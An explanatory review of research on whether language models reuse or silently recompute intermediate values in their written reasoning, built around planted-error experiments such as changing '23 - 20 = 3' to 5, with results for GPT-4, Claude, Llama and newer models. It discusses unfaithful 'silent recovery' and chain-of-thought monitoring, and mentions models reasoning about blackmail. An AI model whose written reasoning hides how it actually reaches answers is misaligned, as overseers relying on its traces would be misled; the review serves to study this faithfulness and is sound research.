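# Do language models reuse or recompute the intermediate results they have already written?

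## What does it mean to copy an earlier result or to recompute it?

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Models usually do better on problems with several steps if they write out the steps before the answer. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, or a trace. In arithmetic, a trace consists largely of intermediate values, which are results that later steps need.

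Someone doing sums on paper reads the number on the line above and continues from it. A language model can do the same, but it can also recompute the number without showing this in the text, because the question and all of the earlier working remain available at every step. When the trace is correct, copying and recomputing look identical because they lead to the same numbers.

Most of what follows uses a small example from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an early paper on the method. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? In the paper's illustration, a model that answers directly writes 27, which is wrong. A model that first sees a worked example writes out its steps and gets 9. Without the words, its trace is "23 - 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9".

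### How a model writes and what it can look back at

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a loop:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is all the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". The model receives the question plus "23 - 20 =" and produces "3". It then receives the same text with "3" appended and produces the next token, repeating this until the answer is complete. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They must write down anything they want to keep, but they don't have to write down every calculation they do along the way.

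In each round of the loop, the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the details for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

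Part of each layer works on every position separately. The other part, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the text, through components known as attention heads. In simplified notation, a head working at position i adds this to the hidden state there:

Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

The xⱼ are the hidden states one layer down, W is a matrix learned in training, and the weights aᵢⱼ sum to one. The head gets these weights by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can read (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The better the match, the more of that position's content it copies. So when the text ends with "3 + 6 =", a head can put most of its weight on the 3 and the 6. It can also put weight on the 23 and the 20. In a standard transformer, attention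 is the only operation that moves information between positions (*Sightline*, 2026), though some hybrid models have other layers that do this too.

The condition j ≤ i means that a hidden state does not depend on later tokens. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves as a lemma that if two texts share their first n tokens, their hidden states at those n positions are the same at every layer.

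A model can also work out only so much in one round. A hidden state reads only from the layer below, so in a model with L layers information makes at most L steps before the next token comes out. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), the only way to get more depth is to write a token and feed it back in. Subtracting 20 from 23 fits into one round, so the model can always recompute the result in the apples example. A long series of dependent steps may not fit. The same paper tested small transformers on word problems of finite groups, where the task is to combine a sequence of elements into a single result. With a chain, the models reached perfect accuracy at every length, and when the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. Such a model cannot redo the work without writing it out, so it has to rely on what it has already written.

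### Changing the 3 to a 5

Suppose an experimenter stops the model after its first step, changes the 3 to a 5, and lets it continue from "23 - 20 = 5,". The 5 is a planted error. The edited text is a prefill, which is text that someone places at the start of a model's reply for the model to continue as if it had written it.

If the model takes the written value and adds 6, it gets 11. If it works out the difference again, it gets 9.

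The test is useful because each route predicts a particular number. Garbling the trace might change the answer simply because garbled text disrupts the model, so we would learn little from that change about the step in question. The same reasoning works outside arithmetic. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses chains of two to six invented facts about made-up names, built so that changing one step leads to one specific different answer.

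An answer of 11 is more informative than an answer of 9. An 11 is hard to explain unless the model used the planted 5, since nothing in the question suggests 11. A 9 shows only that the model reached the correct intermediate value or the correct final answer, not how it did so.

### Where the correct 3 could still come from

There are four places to consider:

- Another written copy. If the trace had gone on "so 3 apples are left" and the experimenter changed only the number after the equals sign, a correct 3 is still there to read. A model that uses it has copied, from a different spot.
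- The operands. 23 and 20 still stand in the question and in the trace, and the model can subtract them again.
- The hidden state at the "=" sign. This is the state from which the model predicted 3 in the first place. It depends only on the text up to "=", so a later edit leaves it exactly as it was, and later tokens can attend to it.
- An open re-check. The model can write a new sentence working out 23 - 20 again, which puts a fresh 3 on the page.

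The state at the "=" sign is the easiest of these to overlook, because the whiteboard comparison suggests that a model keeps only its text. Levy and colleagues say that the model rebuilds exactly the same internal states from its text in every round, although only the text carries over from one round to the next. (In practice, programs store the states to save time, which adds no information.) The state at "=" is therefore present in each later round, with whatever information it held about the 3.

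Later steps do not necessarily use a value that can be read from a model's state. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, could change the number a model wrote by altering its state one token earlier, but also found a value that was readable in a state where it had no effect on the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that states taken from a wrong trace can often be enough to recover the right answer. Layer depth also limits reuse. A later token can read the "=" position only at the matching depth, so a 3 that forms there only near the final layers is available too late for most of the next calculation.

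Editing the text removes one source of a result and leaves the others. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a model that manages files. The researchers edited its finished reasoning so that alpha.log, which it had listed as locked, appeared as unlocked. The trace still contained the remark "don't touch" next to that file and still concluded that report.txt was the only unlocked one. The model acted on that old conclusion, so it was following a part of its reasoning that the edit had missed. Someone who looked only at the edited line might have decided that the model ignores its own reasoning. On the locked-file cases, editing the explicit statements had only about a quarter of the effect of swapping the full reasoning.

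The position of an error decides which written copies survive. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, sort planted errors on this basis. Applied to the apples:

- Writing "25 - 20" is a copying error, because the true 23 stands earlier, in the question.
- Changing the 3 where it first appears is a calculation error. Yee and colleagues note that the model cannot repair this one by looking the value up in earlier text.
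- Changing both 3s, so that the trace reads "23 - 20 = 5, 5 + 6 =", is a propagated calculation error, and the text now seems to confirm the wrong value.

If a model silently recovers from a calculation error, it has either subtracted again or used the state at the "=" sign, which holds what remains of the original calculation. Editing only the 3 cannot show which it did. Strictly speaking, only subtracting again is recomputation. A model that uses the state at "=" neither copies the value from the text nor derives it a second time.

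The model can even produce a 9 without any 3. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers two possible explanations for cases where the trace stays wrong but the answer is right. The model may have memorized the answer to a public problem, or it may ignore the trace and solve the problem again when it writes the answer. The apple problem is a poor test item because it appears with its solution in a widely read paper, so a recent model has quite possibly seen both in training.

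### Names for what happens

Copying means taking a value from text already written, whether to repeat it or to calculate with it. Recomputation means deriving a value again from its inputs although it is already on the page. Both terms describe how the model gets a number, which nobody can observe directly in the text. What a reader can observe is one of these outcomes:

| Outcome | Continuation after "23 - 20 = 5," |
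|---|---|
| Propagation | "5 + 6 = 11" |
| Silent recovery | "3 + 6 = 9", or "5 + 6 = 9" |
| Explicit correction | "That is wrong, 23 - 20 is 3. 3 + 6 = 9" |

Propagation means that the planted error carries through to later values or to the answer. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, show this in a small model they trained on long multiplication. While the model was working out 8493 × 7 = 59451, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471, as the altered carry implies. They also found exceptions. In a multiplication by 1, changing the carry from 0 to 9 did not change the partial product, apparently because the model had learned to copy the other factor and skip the digit-by-digit results.

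In silent recovery, later values are correct and the text never mentions the error. This includes cases like "5 + 6 = 9", where the model repeats the wrong number but then writes the sum that fits the right one. In an explicit correction, the model writes that the value is wrong and replaces it.

Yee and colleagues call silent recovery "unfaithful" and explicit recovery "faithful", while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses the terms "bypass", "self-correct" and "propagate". An older term, "restoration error", comes from *Faith and Fate* (2023), where it describes a correct value that follows from an incorrect computation. That definition covers mistakes the model made itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched ordinary traces for such silent repairs and found none except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Planting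 errors makes up for the shortage of natural examples, but it means studying text that the model did not choose.

A model that recovers and writes 9 may still be influenced by the wrong value, 5. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in models that read images. Each model first reasoned about one picture, then answered the same question about a changed one with its old reasoning still in view. When it gave the correct new answer, the researchers deleted the supporting evidence from that reply and had the model continue. It then gave the old answer 69% of the time, compared with 7% when it had never had the old reasoning.

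### Why the difference matters

People read traces to learn how a model reached its answer, and some safety work depends on this. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose automated monitors that scan traces for signs of misbehavior. They also suggest altering a trace to see whether the answer changes, as one way to measure how much the text matters.

In the apples example, propagation shows that the model used the written value. Silent recovery shows that it did not need the value at that spot, and that the answer came from computation other than the written steps. This is not very alarming for such an easy subtraction, since a model that can redo the step in one round has little need for the written value. Korbak and colleagues base their argument on harder tasks, where a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text.

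Even a value that the model does use shows only the result of a calculation, not how the model did it. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. The program would need these notes, but they would mislead anyone else who took the numbers at face value. Planting the 5 partly guards against this problem, because a model that goes on to write 11 has treated the 5 as a five.

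## How is an experiment with a planted wrong number run and scored?

The apples test changes one number in one trace, so a single 11 or 9 could be luck. Researchers therefore repeat the test on hundreds or thousands of traces and count the outcomes. The test is fairly easy to run, but the counts are harder to interpret correctly.

### The procedure

Experiments of this kind mostly follow the same steps:

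1. Have the model solve a set of problems step by step, and keep the traces that end in the correct answer.
2. Choose a value that a later step needs.
3. Replace it with a wrong one.
4. Delete everything after it.
5. Use the edited trace as a prefill, and let the model continue to an answer.

In a correct trace, the experimenter knows the right value at every step and can't confuse the planted error with one the model made. Yee and colleagues also read the traces by hand and dropped any with faulty or unnecessary steps. A program then picked a number and raised or lowered it by 1, 2 or 3, a method they took from a 2023 blog post by Leo Gao. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* edits each trace a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

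Without the deletion in step 4, the model could read the answer from a surviving "3 + 6 = 9". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much a written answer can matter by giving Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, finished traces with the last third corrupted. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, fell from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the closing sentence "The answer is ...", the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the damage in the first test therefore came from the altered answer line.

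### Letting the model continue, or forcing an answer

In a quicker version of the test, the experimenter adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" straight after the planted error and records the next number the model writes. The model then answers without writing any further steps.

This leaves the model no room to write "that is wrong, 23 - 20 is 3". It can only recover without writing a correction, and a model that would have caught the error two sentences later seems to have accepted it. The model also has to do all the remaining steps in one round. In the apples problem that is a single addition, but in a longer problem the answer may be wrong because the model couldn't do that many steps at once.

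Another reason to prefer a continuation, given in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, is that a model asked for the answer in a separate turn may solve the problem again from the question. Continuing the trace probably makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the question is still in the context.

Forcing an answer is useful for studying the answer readout, the last stage, in which the model turns a finished trace into a final answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) does this by placing a wrong number just before the marker that announces the answer. Yee and colleagues use both methods. They first let the model finish its trace freely, then ask for the number alone in a second query, which makes the answers easy to compare.

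### The "adding mistakes" test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A chat model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections. It wrote 100 traces for each question, about four sentences long on average. A second model rewrote one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake, which was plausible at least 80% of the time. The first model continued the trace from that sentence and then chose an answer.

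One example question is about an invented people, the Huhulians. Of them, 30% own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The question still contained the correct figure, but the model calculated "20% of 30%" and got 6% instead of 7.2%. 6% was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had used the planted number.

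For each position of the mistake, Lanham and colleagues counted how often the final answer stayed the same. They combined these counts into one score per collection, where 0 means mistakes never changed the answer and 1 means they always did.

| Collection | Score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
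| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Mistakes in the trace changed the answer most often in algebra, where the model did badly without a trace. They rarely changed it on the easy science questions, which the model could answer without one. On LogiQA, writing a trace barely improved accuracy, yet mistakes changed the answer fairly often, so a model can depend on its trace without gaining much from it.

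The paper also reports that larger models rely less on their traces. To save computing time, Lanham and colleagues measured this by counting how often each model gave the same answer with and without a trace, instead of using the mistake test. On seven of the eight collections, the trace changed the answer more often in a 13-billion-parameter model than in the largest one. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the answers matched more often for larger models and easier sums.

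Two answers also match when the model is right both times, whatever it does with its trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found a similar trend in some of them. Weak models often favored one answer letter, which also produces matches, so they divided the match rate by how often a model repeats its letter after the options are shuffled. The corrected measure followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit). The trend with size is therefore weak evidence about what larger models do with a planted number.

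### Three shares

Lanham and colleagues recorded only whether the answer changed. In arithmetic, the experimenter can also check which number the model writes next. Call the correct value v, the planted value v′, and the next calculation that needs the value g. The next dependent value then falls into one of three groups:

- it fits the error: g(v′)
- it fits the truth: g(v)
- it fits neither

Dividing each count by the number of edited traces gives three shares, E, T and N, which sum to 1. In the apples example, v is 3, v′ is 5 and g adds 6, so the three groups are answers of 11, answers of 9 and all other answers.

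E is the rate at which the planted number propagates to the next step. T includes both silent recoveries and explicit corrections. N includes cases like "5 + 6 = 12", where the model used the planted value but added incorrectly, and continuations that break off or turn to something else.

In an example with invented counts, two models each continue 100 edited traces, and each gets 60 final answers right. For simplicity, neither model switches between the planted number and the correct one after the next dependent value.

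| Invented counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit could not affect the answer | 20 | 0 |
| Next value fits the truth | 40 | 60 |
| Next value fits the error | 36 | 10 |
| Next value fits neither | 4 | 30 |
| Final answer correct | 60 | 60 |

The two models have the same final accuracy. But 20 of model A's correct answers come from harmless edits, such as a changed step number, and involve no recovery. Without them, model A's shares are E = 0.45, T = 0.50 and N = 0.05. Model B's are E = 0.10, T = 0.60 and N = 0.30. Most of model B's wrong answers don't follow from the planted number, and the interruption itself may have caused them. Counting every wrong answer as propagation would give 40% for both models.

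Some studies report only accuracy. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gives an average drop of 18% after a mathematical error, which combines E and N. The position of the wrong number can also matter. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered accuracy by about 52%, compared with 15% for one in the second step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found the opposite order, with wrong answers after 33.5% of early edits and 22.5% of late ones, probably because the model still had part of the trace to write after a late edit. A number in the last step is often the answer itself, so there is no later value that could show a recovery.

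It also makes sense to score the final answer separately from the next dependent value, because a model can write 11 and notice the problem a line later. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* checks both the continued reasoning and the answer against the truth.

Dividing T into silent and explicit recoveries requires a reader's judgment, which makes the counts less reliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used a language model as the reader, and it labeled anywhere from 4% to 89% of the non-propagating continuations as silent, depending on the wording of its instructions. Yee and colleagues used human readers, but their "faithful" group is wider than explicit correction because it includes cases where the model redoes the calculation without mentioning an error. Rates of silent recovery from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

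Even a program that only checks whether the final answer is right can make mistakes. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, two human readers judged that 40% of a small sample of cases scored as propagations were really silent recoveries. The program had misread answers that were words or option letters. Whole-number answers largely avoid this problem.

### What can distort the counts

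A program that searches a trace for digits will also find numbers that aren't used in the calculation, such as those in step labels and names (Yee and colleagues mention "horse #7"). Changing one of these produces a correct answer that looks like a recovery. Yee and colleagues checked their edits by hand for this and other faults. Of the 300 GPT-4 traces they started with in each condition, between 203 and 295 remained.

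The correct value may also appear elsewhere. The usual control is to edit its first appearance, delete all later text, and search the question and the earlier steps for it, including other forms such as "half" for 0.5 or 70% for 0.7. The result expected from the planted value should not already appear in the text either. If 17 is planted in the apples trace, a model that reuses it would write 17 + 6 = 23, but 23 is already in the question, so the model might have copied it from there. Planting 5 avoids this problem because the expected result is 11, which appears nowhere.

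A model can use the planted value and still reach the right answer. If the question were whether the cafeteria has enough apples for eight children, 9 and 11 would both give "yes". Rounding and multiple-choice options can hide an error in the same way. To prevent this, the experimenter first calculates the answer that follows from the planted value and discards the item if that answer is still correct.

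Keeping only correct traces favors problems that the model finds easy, where it can also redo a step easily. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* kept 7,691 of 11,390 questions and lost proportionally more of the hard ones. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used only problems that all nine of its models had solved. This makes the comparison between models fair, but problems that the smallest model can solve are presumably easy for the largest. Reporting the shares by difficulty, for instance by the number of steps, shows how much the result depends on the selection.

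Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so a second continuation of the same trace can end differently even if nothing was edited. Yee and colleagues turned the randomness off, which gives repeatable results but shows only one of the paths the model might take. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations of every edited trace and focused on whether at least five reached the right answer. A useful control is to cut the original trace at the same place, leave the number unchanged and let the model continue. The planted error can't have caused any wrong answers in that run.

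The number of traces affects how precise E is. In the invented example, model A's E of 0.45 comes from 80 traces, so its 95% margin is about 11 percentage points either way. Eight continuations of one trace don't count as eight traces, because they share the same problem and the same edit.

The last difficulty is that the model didn't write the planted text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, inserted sentences into models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next lines in 24.5% of cases. The figure was 11.4% for sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point. An experiment that plants text from another source may underestimate how much a model relies on its own.

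Some models can also tell when text is not theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted statements that went against a model's stable preferences, such as which kind of video game it would choose. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, disowned 9% to 35% of these texts and never disowned its own. When the researchers altered its reasoning, it returned to its original preference in about a quarter of cases while still accepting the altered text as its own, which looks much like silent recovery. In the study, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model disowned the text, and unfamiliar content mainly affected whether it went back to its old answer.

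Changing one number in the model's own trace avoids most of the difference in style, but the planted number is still one the model would be unlikely to write. A model that reliably writes 3 would hardly ever write 5 there. Experiments can avoid this problem by using the model's own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests artificial errors and the model's own errors separately, cutting the trace right after the first error in both cases. However, suitable natural errors can be scarce. Among 74 wrong traces from GPT-4, Yee and colleagues found only 7 in which the model had made a calculation error and carried it forward.

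Another check is to make harmless edits and see whether they also lower accuracy. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes comparing a slightly corrupted trace with the model's own trace, a correct trace from elsewhere and an irrelevant text of the same length. If the inserted correct trace lowers accuracy as much as the corrupted one, the wrong number is not the cause. Von Recum and colleagues found that even a paraphrase of the model's own reasoning can lower accuracy, so it is worth measuring the effect of a harmless edit rather than assuming it has none.

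### What a no-reasoning baseline adds

Boman's list also includes a direct answer, where the model must answer the question without writing any steps. Garcia requires accuracy with the trace to be clearly higher than this baseline. Otherwise, a correct answer after a planted error is no evidence about the trace, because the model could have answered from the question alone. Lanham and colleagues' easy science questions fail this condition because accuracy was 96% with or without the trace. Garcia's GSM8K problems meet it, since Qwen 2.5-3B solved 97% of them with a trace and 6% without.

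The baseline measures only whether the model can solve the whole problem in one go. A model that can't solve a five-step problem this way may still subtract 20 from 23 instantly, which is all it needs to repair the planted 5. A second baseline would test this by giving the model only "23 - 20 =" and requiring an immediate answer. If the model fails on the whole problem but gets this step right, a recovery probably comes from redoing the step.

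The baselines also make propagation easier to interpret. A model that can't do the subtraction will probably use the planted 5 because it has no better number. But if a model reliably gets 3 when asked directly and still writes 11 after the planted 5, it has used the written number even though it could have worked out the right one.

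## How often do planted errors reach the answer, and which ones are repaired?

In 2023, Leo Gao tried the planted-number test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. He shifted one random number in each correct trace by up to 3. A model that only calculated from the written numbers would nearly always get a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 still got the right answer in 68% of cases. The base version of GPT-4, before chat training, did so in 63%, and the older GPT-3.5 in 33%. Gao's sample was 100 per setting, so each figure could easily be off by 9 points or more.

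Gao also tested whether GPT-4 recovered only because the problems were easy enough to solve without a trace. On problems that GPT-4 got wrong when it had to answer at once, it still recovered in 65% of cases. GPT-4 had to write out some steps for these problems, but it mostly didn't need the particular number that Gao had changed.

A better objection is that many of those numbers were copies. Of the six numbers in the apples trace, "23 - 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9", only the first 3 and the 9 are new results. The 23, the 20 and the 6 come from the question, and the second 3 repeats the first. If an experimenter changes the second 3 to a 4, the model can still read the correct value a few characters earlier. In Gao's own attribution analysis, the 9 appeared to depend more on the first 3 than on the second. Random edits often hit copied numbers like this one, which the model can restore with almost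 no computation.

The objection leads to the hypothesis that the more work it takes to derive a value again, the less often a model will repair it. Looking up a copy takes very little work, a short subtraction takes slightly more, and a result that took ten steps may take more than the model can do without writing out the steps. If the hypothesis is right, we can't infer much about hard steps from a high recovery rate on easy ones. A rival idea is that models treat an odd number as a typo and carry on with the number they expected. In that case, how wrong the number looks should also matter.

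### Copies, calculations and repeated errors

Yee and colleagues separated these cases. They used school word problems from MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K. They had checked their edits by hand, so a right answer after a calculation error meant that the model had recovered.

Only GPT-4 took part in the comparison of error types. The rates below pool the four collections:

| Planted error | Recovered | "Faithful" | "Unfaithful" |
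|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error | 97% | 66% | 31% |
| Calculation error | 77% | 57% | 20% |
| Calculation error, repeated | 41% | 18% | 23% |

A recovery is "faithful" here if the repair is visible, even if the model only writes the correct value straight after the wrong one. In an "unfaithful" recovery, the correct value appears later with no sign of where it came from, or after incoherent text.

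Copying errors were the easiest to repair, as the objection to Gao's test predicts, but copies don't explain his high figure of 68%, which included them. On GSM8K alone, GPT-4 recovered from 79% of calculation errors with no correct copy left to read, so it clearly did more than look numbers up. The 11-point difference means little because the two tests differed in other ways, including how carefully the traces were selected.

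The last row is harder to explain by the difficulty of the repair. Recovery fell by almost half when both 3s in the apples trace were changed instead of one, although the subtraction was just as easy. The second wrong copy seems to count as evidence for the first. On GSM8K the drop was even larger, from 79% to 26%.

A model sometimes carries a planted error into one step of a solution and then uses the correct value in the next. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared. GPT-4 used the wrong number to work out Daisy's money and got $173. When it added up all three amounts, however, it wrote $125 for Samantha, so its total was $398 instead of $400.

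Another trace divided 60 yogurts into sets of 4, and the experimenters changed the result from 15 to 16. GPT-4 added ".5" after the 16, then multiplied $5 by 16.5 to get $82.50. The planted value would have given $80 and the correct one $75. The edit led to the wrong answer, but this isn't propagation in the strict sense because GPT-4 used 16.5 rather than the planted 16.

### Small and large errors

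In a separate experiment, Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to the same numbers in the same traces. This one also covered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Pooled over the four collections again:

| Model | Shift | Recovered | "Faithful" | "Unfaithful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 76% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 64% | 3% | 61% |
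| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 49% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 89% | 16% | 73% |

A larger shift doesn't make the correct value any easier to work out, so for each model the error is equally hard to repair in both rows. The difference must come from how the model reacts to the wrong number. To recognize that "23 - 20 = 5" is wrong, it needs at least a rough estimate of the result. It can recognize that "23 - 20 = 104" is wrong without one, because subtracting 20 from 23 can't give more than 23.

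The matched pairs also put a limit on what cost can explain. After the large shift GPT-4 restored 97% of the values, so it was able to restore nearly all of them. Most of the 24% that it left wrong after the small shift must therefore have been values it could have put right. For a rough estimate, write the recovery rate as d × r, where d is the share of planted errors that the model disregards or doubts, and r is the share of those for which it then gets the right value. If r is the same for both shifts and d can't exceed 1, then d after the small shift was at most 0.76/0.97, or 78%, for GPT-4. For Llama it was at most 55%. (This assumes that a large error doesn't also make the model work more carefully, which it may well do.)

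The models differed most in how they recovered. GPT-4 usually corrected the number explicitly, and did so more often when the error was larger. Claude 3 Opus rarely made explicit corrections. It recovered from 89% of the large errors, but its traces showed a visible repair in only 2%, so counting explicit corrections would greatly understate how often it recovered.

Yee and colleagues take these opposite movements as a sign that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery, and write that whatever raises one lowers the other. But in Llama, larger errors raised both. The counts would also fit a simpler account, in which all three models detect errors in a similar way but have learned different habits about mentioning them, and reading the text isn't enough to tell which account is right.

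The models relied less on the trace when the text before the planted number contained typos. The experimenters replaced ten random non-digit characters in that text, leaving the calculation unchanged. Recovery rose from 77% to 87% for GPT-4, from 60% to 68% for Llama and from 68% to 99% for Claude. Almost none of Claude's recoveries in the altered text included a visible repair.

The other experiment added an instruction to notice and fix mistakes to the usual opening, "Let's think step by step". This raised recovery less than the typos did. GPT-4's recovery rate rose to 82% and Claude's to 75%, while Llama's showed no detectable change. Claude's visible repairs rose by twelve points, from 3% to 15%, but its total recovery rose by only eight, so some of the new visible repairs probably replaced silent ones.

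### Newer models, and a gap between small and large

*Fragile Thoughts* tests 13 newer models, from Ministral 3B to GPT 5.2, on 100 GSM8K problems. Each model received the first steps of a solution and finished it, once from the correct steps and once from steps with a wrong result in one equation, such as "9 * 4 = 15". Average accuracy fell from 96% with the correct steps to 78% with the error.

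No model behaved much like that average. Ministral 3B lost 58 points, Gemma 3 4B lost 56, Llama 3.1 8B lost 35, Ministral 8B lost 29 and GPT-4o-mini lost 25. The other eight lost 4 points on average. Among these, Llama 4 Scout lost 5 and GPT 5.2 lost 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it. With 100 problems, differences of a few points between the larger models could be due to chance.

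The researchers also fitted a line relating model size to robustness, which is accuracy after the error divided by accuracy without it. On that line, robustness rises by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The slope depends on guesses, because the makers of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't publish the models' sizes, and the researchers assumed values between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters for most of them. None of the models with known sizes has between 8 and 109 billion parameters. The small models are fragile and most of the large ones aren't, but we can't tell from these data whether robustness changes gradually with size.

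The examples cover the same range as the older tests:

- GPT-4o-mini read that "42 + 14 = 54" buttons, halved the 54 and answered 27. The right answer is 28.
- Gemini 3 Flash read "40 - 7 = $89", wrote the correct $33 and added a note that the partial solution had a typo.
- Mistral Large read the same line and began by proposing to review the solution and correct any mistakes. It then recalculated every amount, including the $33, without ever saying which one had been wrong.

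These examples don't compare the models fairly. The error 54 is only 2 away from the correct 56, while 89 is absurd for 40 − 7, and we have seen that the size of an error matters a lot. Judging by their replies, Gemini and Mistral also treated the steps as somebody else's work. A model may look for mistakes in someone else's partial solution that it would overlook in its own, so the small losses of the large models may overstate how well they repair their own traces.

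Another part of the study left the correct equation in place and added a false one after it, as the opinion of the problem's author: "3/4*4000 = 3000. The problem author thinks 3/4*4000 = -8528". That cost only 3 points on average, though Llama 3.1 8B lost 17. A false number does much less harm when the right one stands next to it, even if someone with apparent authority vouches for it. (The false numbers could also be wildly implausible, as this one is, which must have helped.)

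### Mistakes the models made themselves

A planted error always changes a step that the model had got right. When the model makes its own mistake, it may fail again if it repeats the step. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, three versions of DeepSeek-R1, all trained to reason at length, reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases with a planted error, even though their reasoning never corrected it. When their own unedited reasoning had gone wrong, they reached the right answer in only about 7% to 11% of cases.

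Models also repeat their own mistakes for reasons other than inability. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo 3, a small open model with published versions from successive stages of training. He compared an early version, which had learned from example answers, with the final one, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each version wrote traces for 100 sums of two-digit or four-digit numbers. Dalton then removed the final answer from every trace and had each version supply the answers for both its own traces and the other's.

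| Trace | Early version answers correctly | Final version answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| From the early version | 89% | 91% |
| From the final version | 96% | 95% |

Both versions did slightly better with no trace. On ten sums, the early version's trace led to a wrong answer, although both versions could get the sum right directly. When given these ten traces, the early version repeated the wrong answer every time, while the final version repeated it seven times and recovered in the other three.

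This counts against the simplest form of the cost-of-repair hypothesis, because the models mostly followed the wrong trace even though the whole sum was easy enough to do in one go. One reason may be that a nearly finished trace often already contains the total, so the model only has to copy it. The difference between ten and seven could be chance. Over all 100 sums, Dalton found no reliable evidence that the later training had changed how strongly the model followed a trace.

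He also stopped the traces two-thirds of the way through and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy was only 17% to 22%, although most of the traces were on their way to the right answer. A half-finished trace can evidently prevent a model from giving an answer it could have given without a trace.

On harder problems, models are less likely to stick to a wrong start. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) had five reasoning models solve problems from three mathematics competitions and a science olympiad. They cut off the last quarter of each trace, had the model write it again and checked whether it reached the same answer. They counted only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

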